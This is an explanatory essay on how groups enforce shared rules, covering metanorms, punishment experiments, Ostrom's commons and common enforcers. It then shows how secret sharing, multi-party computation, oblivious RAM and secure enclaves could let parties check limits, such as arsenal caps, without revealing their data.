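The advantage of free riding also shrinks with each level of punishment. Suppose everyone makes a mistake one time in twenty. A player who never punishes defectors gains an advantage over punishers whenever another player defects by mistake. A player who punishes defectors, but not those who let defection pass, gains an advantage only when one player defects by mistake and another then mistakenly lets it pass, which happens one time in four hundred for any given pair. Henrich and Boyd argue that this advantage soon becomes so small that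 a slight tendency to copy the majority outweighs it. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* by Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) relies on a similar effect. Cooperators give up the same amount however many others cooperate, but punishers give up very little once almost nobody needs punishing. In Axelrod's game, however, vengefulness can drift away when so few players need punishing.

All of this assumes that everyone agrees on who is guilty. Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017), in *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*, simulated 100 players who helped only those with a good reputation. They compared several norms for assigning reputations, including these two:

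- Under "stern-judging", anyone who helps a person with a bad reputation gets a bad reputation too. This is a metanorm, with refusal of help as the punishment.
- Under "staying", a player's reputation doesn't change when it deals with somebody who has a bad reputation, whether it helps or refuses.

When all players shared a public verdict on each player, each norm kept out consistent defectors in all 100 trials. When players formed their own opinions and sometimes made mistakes, the staying norm succeeded in 97 trials and the stern-judging norm in only 9. A player who rightly refused to help an offender looked guilty to any observer who thought well of the offender, and then lost help too. Punishing people who fail to punish therefore seems to need a public record of who broke the rule. Without one, it is safer to leave them alone. The players in this simulation only withheld help, so the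 result probably applies better to trade sanctions than to closing a sluice by force.

### Punishment and revenge in the laboratory

People often punish when it brings them no benefit. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed this in an experiment with 240 students in groups of four (*Altruistic punishment in humans*, *Nature*, 2002). Each student received 20 units of money and could put any number into a common project. Every unit contributed paid 0.4 to each member, so it returned 1.6 units to the group as a whole but left the contributor 0.6 worse off. In half of the rounds, members could then pay 1 unit to take 3 from another member. The groups changed after every round and nobody met the same person twice, so a punisher could not benefit from the offender's later good behaviour.

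Even so, 84 per cent of the students punished somebody at least once, mostly for contributing less than average. About three quarters of them contributed at least 15 units in the last round with punishment, while about three quarters contributed 5 or fewer in the last round without it. If real parties behave like this, the second-order problem is less severe than in a model where everyone punishes only when it benefits them.

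The students who lost money could not retaliate. Nikiforakis (2004) allowed retaliation in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*. Groups played ten rounds under similar rules, with an extra stage in which punished members could spend money to punish whoever had punished them. When groups changed every round, members retaliated against a quarter of the 136 punishments, usually with equal or greater force. In the final round, members contributed an average of 3.08 units, compared with 1.78 when nobody could punish and 9.25 in a separate session where they could punish but not retaliate.

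The averages over all ten rounds are less clear. Nikiforakis gives 3.77 units with retaliation, 5 per cent more than without any punishment, but his three sessions of twelve people average 5.03, which would be 40 per cent more. Both figures are far below the 10.4 units in the session without retaliation. The later article, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), reports that cooperators punish less when they fear revenge, that cooperation breaks down, and that groups earn less than they would with no punishment.

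Playing for longer does not seem to solve this. Engelmann and Nikiforakis ran an experiment over thirty rounds with many ways to retaliate, and found no systematic increase in earnings over groups that could not punish. Communication looks more promising. In *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* (2016), groups whose members could recognise each other from round to round contributed and earned more whenever they could communicate, whether or not they could retaliate. States and companies can also recognise each other and talk, so they are probably better placed than Nikiforakis's changing groups of strangers. A secret vote on punishment would help further, because the offender would have nobody in particular to blame.

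Some people also punish cooperators who have done nothing to them. In *Antisocial punishment across societies* (*Science*, 2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter report a similar ten-round game with 1,120 people in 16 cities. They define antisocial punishment as punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. It was rare in cities such as Boston and Melbourne, but almost as common as punishment of free riders in Muscat and Athens. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 18 of the 20 units in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens. Antisocial punishment was more common where people thought the rule of law was weak and were more willing to excuse offences such as tax evasion. Some of it was probably revenge for earlier punishment.

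A right to punish that supports cooperation in one group may produce feuds in another, and designers may not know which to expect. This is a serious problem for schemes that span many countries.

### Rewarding the parties that enforce

The other villages could reward those that march instead of punishing those that stay at home. In a 1986 article in *Econometrica*, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved that such rewards can make punishment worthwhile for patient players. The players hold down an offender's results long enough to cancel the gain from the offence. Afterwards, those who did their part permanently receive slightly better terms. Anyone who shirks loses the better terms and becomes the next target.

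On the river, each village that marched might get extra water worth a quarter of a sack in every later season. If each season again counts nine tenths as much as the one before, the extra water is worth 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 sacks in total, a little more than the 2 sacks that marching costs. The offender can supply the water, so innocent villages lose nothing. But the villages need to know who marched, and must be able to reward one village without rewarding the rest.

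The rewards may have to be part of the formal rules, because people don't seem to offer them spontaneously. *Cooperation in social dilemmas* (2008), by Toko Kiyonari and Pat Barclay, reports three experiments in which participants could reward and punish each other for what they did in a cooperative game. People supported those who had rewarded cooperators, either by rewarding them or by punishing members who hadn't rewarded cooperators. But they didn't reward members who punished free riders, punish members who failed to do so, or even approve of punishers more than non-punishers.

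This weakens the case that metanorms emerge by themselves, and it undermines a common explanation of why people punish. According to Eriksson (2017), in *Informal punishment of non-cooperators*, the influential theory of "strong reciprocity" assumes that punishers gain a good reputation, but Kiyonari and Barclay found no sign of this.

Replacing punishment with rewards for keeping the rule, as their results might suggest, can be expensive. Rewards are due every season, while a credible threat costs almost nothing as long as everybody complies. Paying parties not to build weapons would also encourage them to threaten to build some. Rewarding only the enforcers avoids both problems but gives them a reason to find innocent parties guilty, so whoever decides that a violation took place should not collect the reward.

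### A common enforcer

The villages could also pay a guard. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, by Karl Sigmund and three colleagues (*Nature*, 2010), compares this "pool punishment" with punishment by individuals. Members pay into a fund for punishment before they know whether anyone will cheat, much as taxpayers fund a police force. Second-order free riders are then easy to identify even when nobody over-draws, because they haven't paid for the guard. If the villages had to march themselves, those unwilling to do so would go unnoticed until somebody over-drew.

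The disadvantage is that the guard costs the same whether or not anyone cheats. In simulations where players copied successful strategies and could opt out of the common project, individual punishment won if nobody punished second-order free riders, because it was cheaper. When players did punish them, pool punishment took over because it was more stable, even though it was more expensive.

A guard strong enough to be useful is also dangerous. If each of the five villages has ten people, a guard of eleven can overpower any one village, and any two villages can still stop it. A guard that can defeat three colluding villages needs thirty-one people, and four villages then have to unite to stop it, although the villages hired a guard because they had trouble getting two to march. In general, the more conspirators a common enforcer can defeat, the more parties it takes to restrain it, and if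 a nightwatchman can defeat everyone, nobody outside it can restrain it.

Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky explain how a community might control such an enforcer in *Sustaining Cooperation*, a 2020 article that compares specialised enforcers with enforcement by the community. In their model, punishing is a burden for enforcers, so they need a reason to do it. If enforcers can punish effectively, the best arrangement is for them alone to punish ordinary offenders while everyone else keeps cooperating. The community withdraws cooperation only when enforcers fail to act.

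An example shows why the community shouldn't use that sanction on everyone. Suppose the guard receives 1 sack a season in fees, and punishing an offender costs the guard 4 sacks. If the guard values each season nine tenths as much as the one before, future fees are worth 9 sacks, so the guard will punish offenders if failing to do so means losing those fees. But if the villages stop cooperating with one another after every over-draw, the fees end whether or not the guard acts, so the guard has no reason to act. But Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that the community should sanction offenders itself when enforcers are ineffective.

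The arrangement works only while the enforcer needs the community. Thirty-one fighters can take their fees by force, and automated fighters may not need the villages' grain. A weaker version would pool the money but leave the force divided among the villages. They would pay into a common store that reimburses those that march. The storekeeper could refuse to pay out or favour friends, but could not conquer anyone. This would be slower than having a single enforcer, because the villages would still have to gather before acting.

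### Small penalties in long-lived commons

Rural communities have handled disputes like the one on the river for centuries. In her book *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared irrigation systems, forests, pastures and fisheries that their users managed. The systems that lasted tended to use graduated sanctions, which start small and increase if the offence is serious or repeated.

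Surprisingly, small penalties work. Ostrom explains that most users are willing to keep the rules as long as others mostly do. A small fine reminds the offender that people are watching and reassures everyone else that others are complying too. A heavy fine for someone who broke a rule in a bad year might only create resentment. She recounts a case from Japan, described by Margaret McKean, in which many villagers entered a closed common to cut poles because their vegetables would otherwise have failed. The village upheld the rule but accepted that the need was real, and the offenders donated to the local school.

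These communities also made enforcement easy or even rewarding. Where farmers take water in turns, the next farmer is usually waiting at the channel when the current one's turn ends. Each stops the other from cheating while looking after his own water. In some Japanese villages, the guards could keep the cash and sake they demanded from people they caught breaking the rules.

This may explain how small penalties persist in practice even though they destroyed the norm in the metanorms game. An onlooker who risks losing only 0.9 for staying silent won't give up 2 to punish a defector. But if the onlooker loses only 0.2 by punishing, they again need to expect an average of only 0.22 people to punish their silence. Making it easier to punish defectors can therefore encourage enforcement as much as a harsher penalty for silence, and does much less harm if the accusation is wrong.

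Ostrom's successful cases are ones that lasted, though she also examined several that failed. Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found good support for most of her principles. The small first penalty transfers least well to catastrophic risks, because a laboratory's first offence may itself be the catastrophe, as when it releases an engineered pathogen. A small penalty is better suited to offences such as filing a report late.

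### Enforcing rules that harm everyone

The metanorm works if players lose less by punishing than by staying silent, whether or not the rule they enforce does any good. In Axelrod's game, a player that everyone sees and punishes loses 171 points. That threat can stop a player from taking 3 points at other people's expense, but it could equally force all 20 players to throw away 100 points each in every round. This is the "or anything else" in the title of Boyd and Richerson's article, which showed that moralistic punishment can stabilise any behaviour that leaves the individual worse off, whether or not it benefits the group.

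Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* gives an extreme example, which LessWrong's *Punishing Non-Punishers* quotes and credits to an idea of Bostrom's. Everyone in a country must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day. If anyone disobeys, speaks against the rules or fails to enforce them, all the others must unite to kill that person. Everyone hates the system, but anyone who stops alone will die, so it can continue without a dictator. Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem also permits this outcome, because it covers nearly any result that leaves each player better off than the worst the others can inflict, which here is death.

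Real groups do enforce rules that their members privately reject. Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy tested this in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009). In one experiment, people who had gone along with a false consensus about some wines criticised a lone dissenter more harshly in public than in private. They apparently wanted to show that their own agreement was sincere.

In his 2009 essay *Tolerate Tolerance*, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that cooperation needs some punishment of defectors. But he objects to thinking less of people for declining to condemn someone else, since that can lock in an arrangement that harms everyone involved. LessWrong's entry allows an exception if the crime is bad enough. Preventing the release of a deadly pathogen would surely qualify, but people who enforce harmful rules usually think their rules qualify too.

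One proposed safeguard is to keep the rules narrow, so that only a short list of specified acts can be punished. This prevents enforcers from extending a pathogen ban to biology in general. But a narrow rule can still be harmful, as "eight hours of shocks a day" is. The country with that rule is so hard to change because people there must also kill critics and anyone who declines to take part. Narrowness is therefore most valuable in the metanorm. The river villages could penalise a village for failing to march when its turn comes, but not for defending the accused or arguing that the shares are unfair.

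A limit on penalties does more, because it also limits how much a harmful rule can require. If the others can take at most 5 sacks from a village, no village will give up 6 to obey a rule. Freedom to leave has a similar effect. But the limit also weakens useful rules, since a penalty of 5 sacks won't deter a village that expects to gain 20, let alone somebody who wants to destroy the valley. For the worst dangers, it would be better to let the parties seize the weapon or shut the laboratory, and to keep the penalties on people low. This can prevent a catastrophe without creating a threat that could be used to enforce other rules.

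Protecting dissent addresses the reason the country stays stuck. Its citizens can all hate the shocks without knowing that the others do, and the ban on criticism prevents them from finding out. The gains from communication in the experiments on divide-and-rule leaders suggest that open discussion would help the citizens stop together. But the parties that enforce the rules also have to enforce this protection, and they may neglect it when they are most afraid, which is also when a mistaken rule would do the most damage.

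An expiry date would let everyone stop following a formal rule at the same time, since the rule would lapse unless people actively renewed it. Chinese families had bound their daughters' feet for centuries, partly because an unbound daughter would struggle to marry. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in a 1996 article that the practice ended quickly once families joined associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The pledges let families stop together, much as an expiry date would.

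Renewal can become a formality. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was supposed to lapse after a year unless renewed, and presidents kept renewing it for more than four decades. A secret vote would make renewal a better test of what the parties think, especially if it required a large majority. But a ban on engineered pathogens should not lapse because a few members stayed away or held out for concessions. It would be safer if only the penalties for silence could expire. If the parties failed to renew those, the ban would still stand and any party could still enforce it, but no party would have to punish another for declining to join in.

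## How can a computation check a rule without exposing the data?

The parties can act on a violation only if they agree that it happened, but they often have good reason to hide the evidence. A village that publishes how many spears it owns shows its neighbours whether it is worth attacking. On Ethereum, the links that help analysts spot a large holder also expose everyone else's dealings. Since around 1980, cryptographers have developed ways to calculate an agreed answer from secret data without revealing anything else about that data.

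These are forms of oblivious computation, in which whoever runs a calculation, or watches it run, learns nothing about the data beyond the permitted output. The term covers three protections:

- People who calculate something together do not learn one another's inputs.
- The owner of a computer does not learn which parts of its memory somebody else's program is using.
- The holder of a database does not learn which record somebody requested.

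Villages that compare their arsenals need to hide their inputs. An inspector who searches files on a rented computer also needs to hide which files she opens, because her choice of files shows whom she suspects.

### Splitting a secret

Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) starts with a puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. This would take 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's solution, secret sharing, gives each scientist a single number instead.

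It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one does not. To split the number 7 among three holders so that any two can recover it, someone draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and gives each holder a different point on it. If the randomly chosen slope is 3, the line is *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*. The arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts, and 13 becomes 2.

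| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 3 × 1 = 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 + 3 × 2 = 13 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 + 3 × 3 = 16 | 5 |

Holders 1 and 2 see the line go from 10 to 2, a change of −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. One step back from 10 gives them 7. Holders 2 and 3 also find a slope of 3, and two steps back from 2 give −4, which equals 7 modulo 11. Holders 1 and 3 see a change of −5 over two steps, which equals 6 modulo 11, or 3 per step, so they also get 7.

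Without another share, Holder 1 knows only that the line passes through 10 at *x* = 1. A secret of 0 would require a slope of 10, and a secret of 4 would require a slope of 6. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all slopes were equally likely, so Holder 1 can't learn anything about the secret from this share, even with unlimited computing power. The modular arithmetic matters because with ordinary numbers and only positive slopes, a share of 10 would rule out every secret of 10 or more.

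Shamir extends the method from two holders to *k* by using a curve that *k* points determine, such as a parabola for three. He recommends the method for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests". It can also give some people more power than others by giving them more shares. If signing a company's cheque takes three shares, the president might hold three, each vice-president two and every other executive one.

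### Calculating with the shares

Holders can calculate with secrets that none of them knows. Suppose a second secret, 2, is shared using the line 2 + 5*x*, so its shares modulo 11 are 7, 1 and 6. Each holder adds its two shares without sending any messages, which gives 6, 3 and 0. These new shares lie on the line 9 + 8*x*, and any two holders can use them to recover 9, the sum of the secrets.

Multiplication is harder. If the holders multiply their shares instead, they get 4, 2 and 8, which lie on the parabola 3 + 8*x* + 4*x*². It crosses the vertical axis at 3, the correct answer, because 7 × 2 = 14, which is 3 modulo 11. But recovering that answer takes three holders instead of two, and recovering the product of two such results would take five. So after each multiplication, the holders exchange messages, masked with random numbers, to turn the parabola back into a straight line.

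Any calculation a computer can do breaks down into additions and multiplications, so in principle the holders can do it this way. In this method, called secure multi-party computation, several parties compute a joint result while keeping their inputs secret from one another. Cryptographers judge such a protocol by comparing it with an imaginary, incorruptible person who collects the inputs, does the calculation and announces only the answer. The protocol is secure if conspirators, up to a stated number, can do no more harm than they could if that person did the calculation. It therefore gives the parties something close to a trusted guardian, but one that can only perform that calculation.

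### Checking a limit on power

Suppose the five villages agree that none may own more than 30 per cent of the valley's spears. They own 12, 9, 10, 14 and 5, and none wants to reveal its number. They could check the limit as follows.

1. Each village publishes a commitment to its number, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The others cannot read it, and the village cannot change the number afterwards.
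2. Each village splits its number into five shares, any three of which can recover it, and distributes them among the villages. It also proves that the shares match its commitment.
3. The villages add their shares to obtain shares of the total, *T*. A village with *h* spears is within the limit if 3*T* − 10*h* is not negative, and the villages can calculate shares of this figure for every village without any further messages.
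4. They work out whether each figure is negative, keeping the answers as shares. A flag of 1 means that a village is over the limit, and 0 means that it is not.
5. They combine the five flags into one and open only that.

The total here is 50, so the five figures in the third step are 30, 60, 50, 10 and 100, and the final flag is 0. If the fourth village owned 20 spears, the total would be 56 and its figure would be 168 − 200 = −32, so the flag would be 1.

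The comparison with zero is the difficult step. Opening the fourth village's figure of 10 would reveal how close it is to the limit, so the villages add a random mask that none of them knows and open the result. Suppose, in a smaller example, that all numbers are modulo 16, with 0 to 7 standing for themselves and 8 to 15 standing for −8 to −1. A number is then negative exactly when the first of its four binary digits is 1. If the hidden figure is 3 and the mask is 9, the villages open 12. They learn nothing about the hidden figure from this, since any mask was equally likely. They hold the binary digits of 9 as shares, so they can subtract 9 from 12 column by column without seeing the result, and keep only its first digit, 0. If the hidden figure were −3, stored as 13, they would open 6, and the same subtraction would give a first digit of 1.

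Combining the flags is easier. If *u* and *v* are two flags, *u* + *v* − *uv* is 1 when at least one of them is 1. *Truth, Justice, and Secrecy* (2025), which applies secret sharing to the fair division of a resource, uses this formula. The villages apply it four times to get a single flag. If that flag is 1, they know that somebody is over the limit but not who. They could find out by opening the individual flags, and they would be wise to agree beforehand when they may do so.

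Some rules depend on what happened earlier, such as a limit on how much anyone may buy in a year. *Sharing The Secret* (Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to continuous monitoring. In each round, the monitored system sends shares of its latest data to several computers. The computers also store the relevant history as shares, and they reveal one bit, which shows whether the system has broken the rule. The monitored party does not learn the rule. That might suit a commercial auditor, but parties restraining one another should probably publish the rule, because a secret one could test for anything.

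### Other ways to compute on hidden data

Two villages that distrust each other don't have the honest majority that simple secret-sharing protocols need, but they can use oblivious transfer instead. The receiver chooses one of the sender's two messages and does not learn the other, and the sender does not learn which one the receiver chose.

This is enough to multiply two secrets. Suppose village A holds the secret number 4 and village B holds a secret bit, 0 or 1. Village A picks a random number, such as 6, and offers the messages 6 and 6 + 4 = 10. Village B takes the first message as its share if its bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. Village A keeps −6 as its share. The two shares add up to the product, which is 0 if the bit is 0 and 4 if it is 1. Neither village has learned the other's secret.

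Garbled circuits use oblivious transfer to carry out a whole calculation with very few exchanges of messages. One party writes the calculation as a circuit of simple logical gates, then chooses two random labels for every wire, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, it encrypts a small table so that a pair of input labels unlocks only the correct output label. The other party obtains the labels for its own inputs by oblivious transfer and works through the circuit, unlocking one row per gate without learning what the intermediate labels mean. The method can require a lot of encrypted material, since even a simple rule may need thousands of gates.

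With homomorphic encryption, one party can calculate on data that it cannot read. For example, a textbook version of the RSA cipher might encrypt a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after division by 33. Then 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. Somebody who sees only the encrypted numbers can multiply them to get 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. That is the encryption of 8, the product of 2 and 4. This toy cipher is easy to break and supports only multiplication, but fully homomorphic encryption supports both addition and multiplication, and therefore any calculation.

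Whoever holds the decryption key can read the result. In the homomorphic monitoring schemes that Karimi and colleagues review, only the monitored system learns the result, and the monitor cannot verify it. This is a problem for monitoring because a suspect would be the only one to see whether it had broken the rule. The parties could split the key among themselves by secret sharing, but then they again have to assume that not enough of them will conspire to decrypt everything.

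A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Say that a village wants to prove that it knows a number *x* for which 2ˣ leaves a remainder of 13 after division by 23. The answer is 7, since 2⁷ = 128. The proof goes like this:

1. The village picks a random number *k*, say 9, and sends the remainder of 2⁹, which is 6.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and asks for either *k* or *k* + *x*.
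3. If the verifier asks for *k*, the village sends 9, and the verifier checks that 2⁹ leaves 6. If the verifier asks for *k* + *x*, the village sends 5, because exponents here wrap round at 11. The verifier checks that 2⁵ leaves the same remainder as 6 × 13, which is 9 in both cases.

A village that doesn't know *x* can prepare for only one of the two requests, so it fails half the time. Its chance of passing twenty rounds is less than one in a million. The verifier learns nothing about *x*, because it sees either a random number or *x* hidden by a random number. Real proofs use numbers far too large for anyone to find *x* by trial.

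In the power-limit check, more elaborate proofs can show that a village didn't commit to 14 spears and then share out 9, that the shares it gave the other villages all lie on the same curve, and that it followed each later step. They can't show that the number it committed to matches the number of spears it actually has.

### Hiding what the monitor looks up

Encrypting a database does not hide which records people use. Komargodski, Lin and colleagues give a medical example in their slides on private memory access. Someone who sees a program fetch the record for kidney problems learns the diagnosis without decrypting anything. In a monitoring system, the same leak could warn a suspect or reveal that officials are looking up a political opponent.

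An inspector could hide which record she wants by downloading the whole database, but this is slow and gives her everybody's records. Private information retrieval is more efficient if two servers hold copies. To fetch record 5, she sends one server a random list of records, such as 1, 4 and 5. She sends the other server the same list with record 5 removed, or added if it was not there. Each server adds up the records on its list and returns the total, and the difference between the totals is record 5. Each server sees only a random list, but if the servers compare lists, they can tell which record she wanted. Single-server schemes avoid this weakness by relying on encryption, but they need more computation. In either case, hiding the request does not by itself stop her from requesting records she has no right to see. Oblivious transfer protects both sides by hiding her choice from the server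 and preventing her from learning the records she did not choose.

Oblivious RAM hides how a program uses memory on somebody else's machine. In *Software Protection and Simulation on Oblivious RAMs*, Goldreich and Ostrovsky (1995) set out to stop people from working out how a program functions by watching it run. They call a machine oblivious if its sequence of memory accesses is equivalent for any two inputs with the same running time.

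One simple design stores the encrypted records in a tree and assigns each record to a random path from the root to a leaf. To fetch a record, the program reads everything on that record's path, assigns the record to a new random path and writes everything back in encrypted form. The machine's owner can count the requests but sees a random path each time, even if the program keeps asking for the same record.

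Goldreich and Ostrovsky's scheme slowed a program down by a factor that grows with the cube of the logarithm of the memory size, and they argued that in any scheme the factor must grow at least as fast as the logarithm itself. Larsen and Nielsen gave the first general proof of this limit in 2018, for schemes that must handle requests as they arrive, according to *Stronger Lower Bounds for Online ORAM* (2019). *OptORAMa* (2020) reached the limit. With a million records, the logarithm to base 2 is about 20 and its cube is about 8,000. These figures leave out constant factors, which can be large in practice. Still, they compare well with reading all million records each time, and the limit means that no future design can eliminate the slowdown.

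### How much it costs

The calculations in the power-limit check are now fast enough for practical use. Comparisons remain the slowest part. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how long 10,000 of them take in *Efficient Multi-Party Secure Comparison over Different Domains with Preprocessing Assistance*. Their wide-area network simulates a long-distance connection with a delay of a tenth of a second.

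| Length of the numbers | Protection against | Local network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | Parties that only pry | 0.27 s | 6.1 s |
| 32 bits | Parties that also break the protocol | 1.1 s | 11.4 s |
| 64 bits | Parties that only pry | 0.75 s | 13.1 s |
| 64 bits | Parties that also break the protocol | 3.1 s | 26.2 s |

An ordinary processor would do the same comparisons in a tiny fraction of a millisecond. But a few computers checking the limit on behalf of 10,000 parties need only 10,000 comparisons and some steps that take less computation, so even half a minute would be acceptable for a daily check of arsenals or computer chips. It would be far too slow for examining every instruction the chips carry out.

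Karimi and colleagues tested whole monitoring tasks with three monitoring computers. One rule required that a building never contain fewer employees of one type than of another. With 1,000 doors to track, each check took 0.18 seconds. Checking that a program never locked or unlocked any of 1,000 locks twice in a row took 1.27 seconds. An earlier system based on garbled circuits needed at least 18 seconds for comparable rules. The best tool depends on the rule, since homomorphic encryption was about as fast as secret sharing at checking blood-sugar readings but could not feasibly handle the doors or the locks.

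Both sets of results rely on generous assumptions about who colludes. Wang and colleagues use a dealer, a separate party that prepares the random masks in advance and colludes with nobody. In the earlier example, everybody saw the number 12. If the dealer tells even one village that the mask was 9, that village can subtract it and read the hidden figure. Karimi and colleagues prove that their general protocol protects the data as long as one monitoring computer is honest, but in their experiments any two of the three computers could pool their shares and read everything. They also assume that anyone controlling a corrupted computer still follows the protocol and only tries to learn more than they should.

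### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is faster because it computes on unencrypted data inside a protected part of a processor. The parties send it encrypted data, which it decrypts there and is supposed to keep hidden even from the machine's owner. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it ran. In the spear example, the villages would send their numbers to one enclave, check that it was running the agreed program and receive a yes or a no.

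The villages would then have to trust the manufacturer, whose keys the attestation depends on, and trust that nobody tampers with the machine. Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that an attack called TEE.fail defeats the latest protections from all three major chipmakers. The attacker takes three minutes to take control of the operating system and insert a small, cheap device between a memory chip and its slot.

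The attack works because the chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data can produce the same encrypted pattern again, and the device can look for these repetitions. According to SC Media, the researchers could extract the keys that sign attestations, including ones that would let them defeat Nvidia's protections for AI workloads. With such a key, an owner could run any program and falsely certify that it was the agreed one. Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the problem.

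When parties monitor one another, the machine running an enclave may belong to the party under suspicion, which can take as long as it likes to attack it. Enclave makers might reasonably argue that the risk is lower at a reputable cloud company, which guards its buildings and has little reason to attack its own customers. Enclaves look more useful as a second layer of protection for secret shares. If each holder kept its shares in an enclave from a different manufacturer, conspirators would have to break into the hardware as well as agree to cooperate, though a state that owns the machines could probably do both.

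### Lies, leaks and walkouts

The proofs guarantee that the villages calculate correctly from the numbers they enter. If the fourth village owns 20 spears and enters 14, the check will correctly report that 14 is within the limit. The designers of the active shield face the same difficulty with false sensor readings.

Because the limit is a percentage, allies can also cheat by exaggerating how many spears they own. Suppose the five villages own 12, 9, 10, 20 and 5 spears. The fourth has 36 per cent, which is over the limit. If the second village claims to have 15 and the fifth claims 10, the total rises from 56 to 67, and the fourth village's share falls just below 30 per cent even though it reported its own spears truthfully. A limit on the number of spears would not have this weakness, though it would need updating as the valley changed.

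In 2017, the Boston Women's Workforce Council used secure multi-party computation to analyse the pay of 166,705 employees at 114 companies that would not share their raw data. Those companies had fairly little to gain by lying, but a party hiding weapons has much more, so the check needs evidence from outside the calculation that the inputs are true. A tamper-resistant meter could sign its readings, and the protocol could reject unsigned ones. Alternatively, inspectors could visit a village at random, count its spears and ask it to open its commitment. The commitment helps because the village has to fix its number before it knows whether the inspectors are coming. But an inspection reveals the holdings of the village visited, and the parties have to trust whoever makes the meters.

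The permitted answer can also reveal too much. If two people securely calculate their average salary, each can work out the other's. Even yes-or-no answers can reveal too much if the villages repeat the check with different limits. They might first ask whether anyone owns more than 50 per cent of the spears, then 25 per cent, then 37.5 per cent. Each answer halves the range, so after seven questions they know the largest share to within one percentage point, even though the protocol worked correctly every time. The parties therefore have to fix the questions, and how often anyone may ask them, as carefully as they protect the data.

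*Security, Fault-Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) points out that dishonest parties may also leave just after they learn the answer and before the others do. Ignoring their inputs doesn't solve the problem, because it can change the result. For example, if the parties are calculating whether the number of 1s among their inputs is odd or even, someone who entered a 1 can reverse the answer by withdrawing it. If most of the parties are honest, they can hold enough shares to finish without those who left. Otherwise, no method can guarantee in general that either everybody gets the answer or nobody does. The villages could treat leaving as a violation, but a broken connection would look the same.

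### When the holders conspire

Any three of the five villages can pool their shares and work out how many spears each village owns. They can also falsify the verdict. Three points determine a parabola, so a parabola through the two honest villages' shares of the final flag can cross the axis at any value. The three conspirators can calculate which shares would make the flag 0 or 1, and present those instead of their real ones.

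These guarantees rest on a non-collusion assumption, that fewer than a stated number of parties conspire, which is awkward for a scheme meant partly to prevent conspiracies. Three allied villages were already dangerous because they could send thirty people against twenty. By colluding in the computation, they can also learn exactly how weak their victims are before attacking, and certify that nobody has broken the limit.

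Prying is also much harder to notice than marching, because the conspirators only have to copy some numbers to each other while the calculation carries on as normal. An alliance formed ten years from now can use shares its members kept from today. Shamir suggests periodically replacing the shares with points on a new curve, since old and new shares cannot be combined. This helps only if honest holders delete their old shares, and nobody can prove that a copy no longer exists.

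Raising the number of shares needed makes conspiracy harder but obstruction easier:

| Shares needed, out of five | Conspirators who can read the secret | Holders who can block its recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The arrangement in the last row partly removes the need to assume non-collusion. If recovering a village's number takes all five shares and the village keeps one of them, the holders of the other four cannot read the number even if they all conspire. Protocols based on oblivious transfer can calculate under these conditions, but they are usually slower, and any village can stop the calculation. This seems the better choice when a few states or companies check one another and can treat a refusal to finish as grounds for an inspection. Conspirators could still lie about their own holdings, and would learn whatever the permitted answers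 reveal.

People whose data others hold cannot protect themselves this way. A system that monitors millions of residents for signs of bioweapons work would probably divide their data among a handful of operators, because millions of people cannot all take part in every calculation. The residents would hold no shares, so their privacy would depend on the operators not conspiring. The designers could choose operators that distrust each other, such as rival states, or use protocols that make secret coordination harder. But even rival governments might both want to know who is organising against them.

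## How can monitors be held to what they are allowed to see?

The five villages could also use the shares from their spear check to find out which village is weakest, and the cryptography would protect that calculation just as well. Limiting monitors to what they are allowed to see therefore also depends on who chooses the question and who can change it later.

### Five parts of a controlled flow of information

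Bostrom wants surveillance to have "structured transparency", an idea that *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes in general terms. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who may know what, when they may know it and how they may use it. The secret ballot is an ancient example, since everybody learns the result and nobody learns how anyone else voted. The paper divides structured transparency into five parts and illustrates them with a letter.

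| Part | What it requires | In a letter | In the villages' spear check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People who process the information cannot read it | The envelope | Each village splits its number into shares |
| Output privacy | People who receive the result cannot work out the inputs | Leaving private details out | The villages open one yes or no, and limit how often anyone may ask |
| Input verification | Recipients can check where the information came from | The signature | Inspectors count spears at random |
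| Output verification | Recipients can check that the processing was correct | The wax seal | Each village proves that it followed the steps |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the arrangement without the agreement of those entitled to decide | A safe with a combination lock | The villages settle who may change the question |

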